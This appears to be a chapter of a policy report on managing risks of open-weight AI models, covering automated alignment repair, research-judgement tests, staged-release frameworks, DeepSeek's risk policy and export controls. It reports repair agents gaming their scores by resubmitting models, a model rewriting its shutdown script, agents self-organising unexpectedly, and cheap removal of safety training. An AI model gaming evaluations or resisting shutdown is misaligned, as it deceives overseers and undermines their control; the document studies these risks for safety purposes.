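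The best evidence that AI can rebuild some of this know-how comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known faults to repair in open-weight models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

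Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, fine-tuned the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and checked the score. The agents could read one another's results, but they could not train on the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Another AI checked their code before each run.

Each fault had three to five tests. On each test, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

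closed = (*score* − *baseline*) / (1 − *baseline*)

Here *baseline* is the unrepaired model's score and 1 is a perfect score, so a model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each test, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53 percent. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

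For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The repairs still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate run, 12 agents spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter model and reduced all ten faults together.

Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent. But the comparison favored the agents, because the humans never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

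Many holders could afford such repairs. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips they train on. Chen and colleagues have published their code and tests. The agents did not need expert advice, since starting them on a researcher's idea made no difference to their results. Other problems may cost more to solve. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents spent a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 solving most of a single measurable problem.

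The assistant may not have to be as capable as the model it repairs. Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours and some 2,400 training examples to bring an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, to a safety score of 65 percent. The version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. A thief who took an unfinished model might hope to do the same. However, that early version had already received some safety training, and the score covers only the ten faults.

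The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope that it would score higher by chance. Chen and colleagues found this by having another AI read the full records. A holder who ran the agents without such checks might accept a repair that had not worked.

### Why it is harder to know which faults to look for

The agents improved because every attempt got a score, so they could not fix a fault that had no test. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults are new in the strongest models, or were too minor in weaker ones for anyone to write a test. For example, OpenAI had not expected its agents to organise themselves through a package server, so it had no reason to test for that. Other faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and these are too slow and expensive to measure for agents to make hundreds of half-hour attempts.

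Someone therefore has to decide which dangers to study and which ideas are worth the time. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make this kind of judgement. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write AI safety research proposals, which ten safety researchers scored. A model taking the test sees two proposals and must pick the one a researcher preferred.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, made the same choice as the researcher in 60 percent of the 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would do so 77 percent of the time. Random guesses on 92 questions would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent, so Fable 5's result was barely distinguishable from chance. The results of the other models, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, were not distinguishable from chance.

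Some of the errors came from simple biases. A model's estimate of which proposal was better changed by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two was swapped. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, although the models had been instructed not to focus on this.

People find these judgements hard too. When the researchers first scored the proposals alone, they agreed with one another 53 percent of the time, about as often as they would by chance. Baig and colleagues raised agreement to 77 percent by having the researchers discuss their scores, then keeping only cases where one of them was confident and saw a large difference. A company with a single safety expert should therefore not rely too heavily on that person's choice of priorities.

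A commenter on the online announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 150 minutes to read and discuss 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal. The test also measures only agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which research will succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) used a different method and also found AI judgement lacking. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the work of human researchers in four areas of AI. The agents were better at finding the topics people worked on than at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and were furthest behind in expected success. A holder without experts might therefore easily be impressed by a weak plan that is well presented.

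Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why this could be dangerous even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. If the AIs doing the research fail to find a way to make a model safe, the people in charge at least know they have a problem. But the AIs might instead produce a convincing safety assessment containing an error that neither people nor other AIs notice. The people in charge would then use the model, wrongly believing it was safe.

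AI could still help with a new fault once someone has noticed it. Chen and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a tool that would turn a few records of the fault into a realistic test for repair agents to use. If it worked, a developer's published incident report might be enough for someone else with the weights to test and repair their own copy.

### Sharing what developers already know

Developers have less to lose by sharing safety research than by sharing the methods that make their models capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on managing AI's risks often benefits competing companies and countries alike, as long as it reveals no sensitive intellectual property. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the paper, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind,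 Alibaba and Huawei.

Publication has helped spread operating know-how. Moonshot's public tests helped several hosts of Kimi K2 catch up with the company's own service within about ten weeks. Published control tests, such as one that checks whether an agent will edit its own shutdown script, could help in the same way. But publishing know-how only helps if people use it. The Singapore Consensus finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Frontier Security left a connection open even though it could have read the UK institute's sandbox guidance.

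Criminals can also read published control methods. For most methods this does little harm, because a gang that can control its AI agent harms fewer strangers by accident. Details of the filters that stop misuse are more sensitive, because a developer's customers could use them to get around the filters. American officials faced a similar choice over what to share with Pakistan to secure its nuclear weapons. Fences around storage sites were easier to share than locks inside the weapons.

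### When to release the weights

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can use the time before release to learn how the model fails. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, November 2026) proposes rules for doing this. Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, jointly produced the framework, which sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model, should release a yellow-zone model in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back a red-zone model.

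Tse and colleagues want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, not by how it behaves on release. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Unskilled users matter too, because a professional team can remove the safeguards and publish a version that anyone can run.

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Approved security partners tested the model first, a wider group then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer could use such a delay not only to find faults but also to write instructions for people who will run the model without the developer's help.

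The framework does not treat loss of control as a risk of open release, because Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. Concordia's own tests suggest otherwise, since DeepSeek V4 Pro rewrote its shutdown script far more often without guardrails. These tests are weak evidence about ordinary use, but they are a good reason to include the risk in the framework.

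The risk policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 covers loss of control. The company will approve hosted service and the release of weights separately, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will test a model without the guardrails of its hosted service before releasing the weights. The tests cover loss of control, cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and harmful manipulation. DeepSeek then assigns the model one of three levels in each area.

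| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading models | Further risk analysis, and approval by the company's ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading models | The same, plus evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

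Testing the weights without guardrails is sensible because most people who download a model will run it that way. But an attacker can also train away the refusals, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Another weakness is that L1, the level with the easiest rules, lets DeepSeek release a more dangerous model whenever any developer releases a stronger open-weight one. OpenAI's researchers had warned about this gradual escalation.

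Outsiders will also find it hard to check DeepSeek's decisions. The company records the safety margin for an L3 model internally, and the committee consists of its own staff, though it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek does promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose release, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). The policy may still change. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) relies on copies that users had saved, because the policy document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December.

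### The case for restricting access

Voluntary rules bind only the developers that adopt them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They want developers to publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. No open-weight model has yet caused a catastrophe, but they do not find this reassuring, because models are improving quickly and a developer cannot undo a release.

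The Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives recommend restricting use instead, by keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their report of 20 November 2026 says American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting these models because they are cheap and easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

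The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open-weight models, so they object to Chinese models, not to open weights in general. Replacing a Chinese model with an American one might remove the security risk they have in mind, but a company running the American model on its own machines would still have to supply its own monitoring, filters and sandbox.

Export controls can restrict who gets access to a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The order cut people off from models that Anthropic could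 monitor, while open-weight models remained available to download. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

### The case that restriction makes AI less safe

Some people who lose access to one model will look for another. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restrictions without a legal alternative push users towards informal channels and foreign providers that regulators cannot easily inspect. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

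These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase the total risk. Without export controls, the smugglers' customers might have bought far more chips. The survey was about employees ignoring their employers' rules, which is very different from a government limiting the release of weights.

Gomes's argument is stronger for countries that cannot train their own models. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips, and China and the United States together have almost as many regions with such centres as the rest of the world. If people elsewhere cannot legally download weights, they may have to send their data abroad or use an unofficial copy. An unofficial copy is less likely to come with documentation or updates, and its users may be afraid to ask the developer for help.

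Restricting downloads also doesn't stop people from removing a model's safety training in other ways. Gomes notes that researchers spent less than 20 cents on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to undo the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model. OpenAI can at least change that service or close an account.

Restrictions would also harm safety work. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on open-weight models, and Hugging Face needed one to investigate the July break-in. Gomes accepts that restrictions would drive away fewer people if governments also subsidised access to monitored services. The harm therefore depends partly on whether such access is available when the restrictions take effect.

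### Copies already in circulation

None of these measures can recall a file, but some can affect how people use the copies they have.

| Measure | What it can do about existing copies |
|---|---|
| Repair with AI agents | Improve a copy, if the holder wants this and has a test for the fault |
| Published tests and incident reports | Help a holder find faults in an old copy and add controls around it |
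| Staged release and DeepSeek's approvals | Nothing, though they may delay or prevent the next release |
| The House chairs' proposed limits on use | Remove Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure |
| Export controls | Make chips harder to obtain, but leave the files where they are |

If a released model turns out to be too dangerous, Tse and colleagues expect other organisations to take over much of the work of limiting the harm. Websites that distribute weights could check who downloads them, and companies that run the model could monitor its use. Neither step affects someone who already has the file and runs it privately. People also upload altered versions, often without the restrictions that applied to the original. Developers can hide a mark in the weights to help investigators recognise copies, but a determined holder can remove it.

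Gomes proposes that future chips keep a verifiable record of what they run and limit large jobs that nobody has checked. This could affect private copies too, because every copy needs chips to run on. Gomes thinks it would probably require an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would take years to have much effect, because the chips already in use lack these features. It would work best for models as large as Kimi K3, while small ones that run on laptops would largely escape it.
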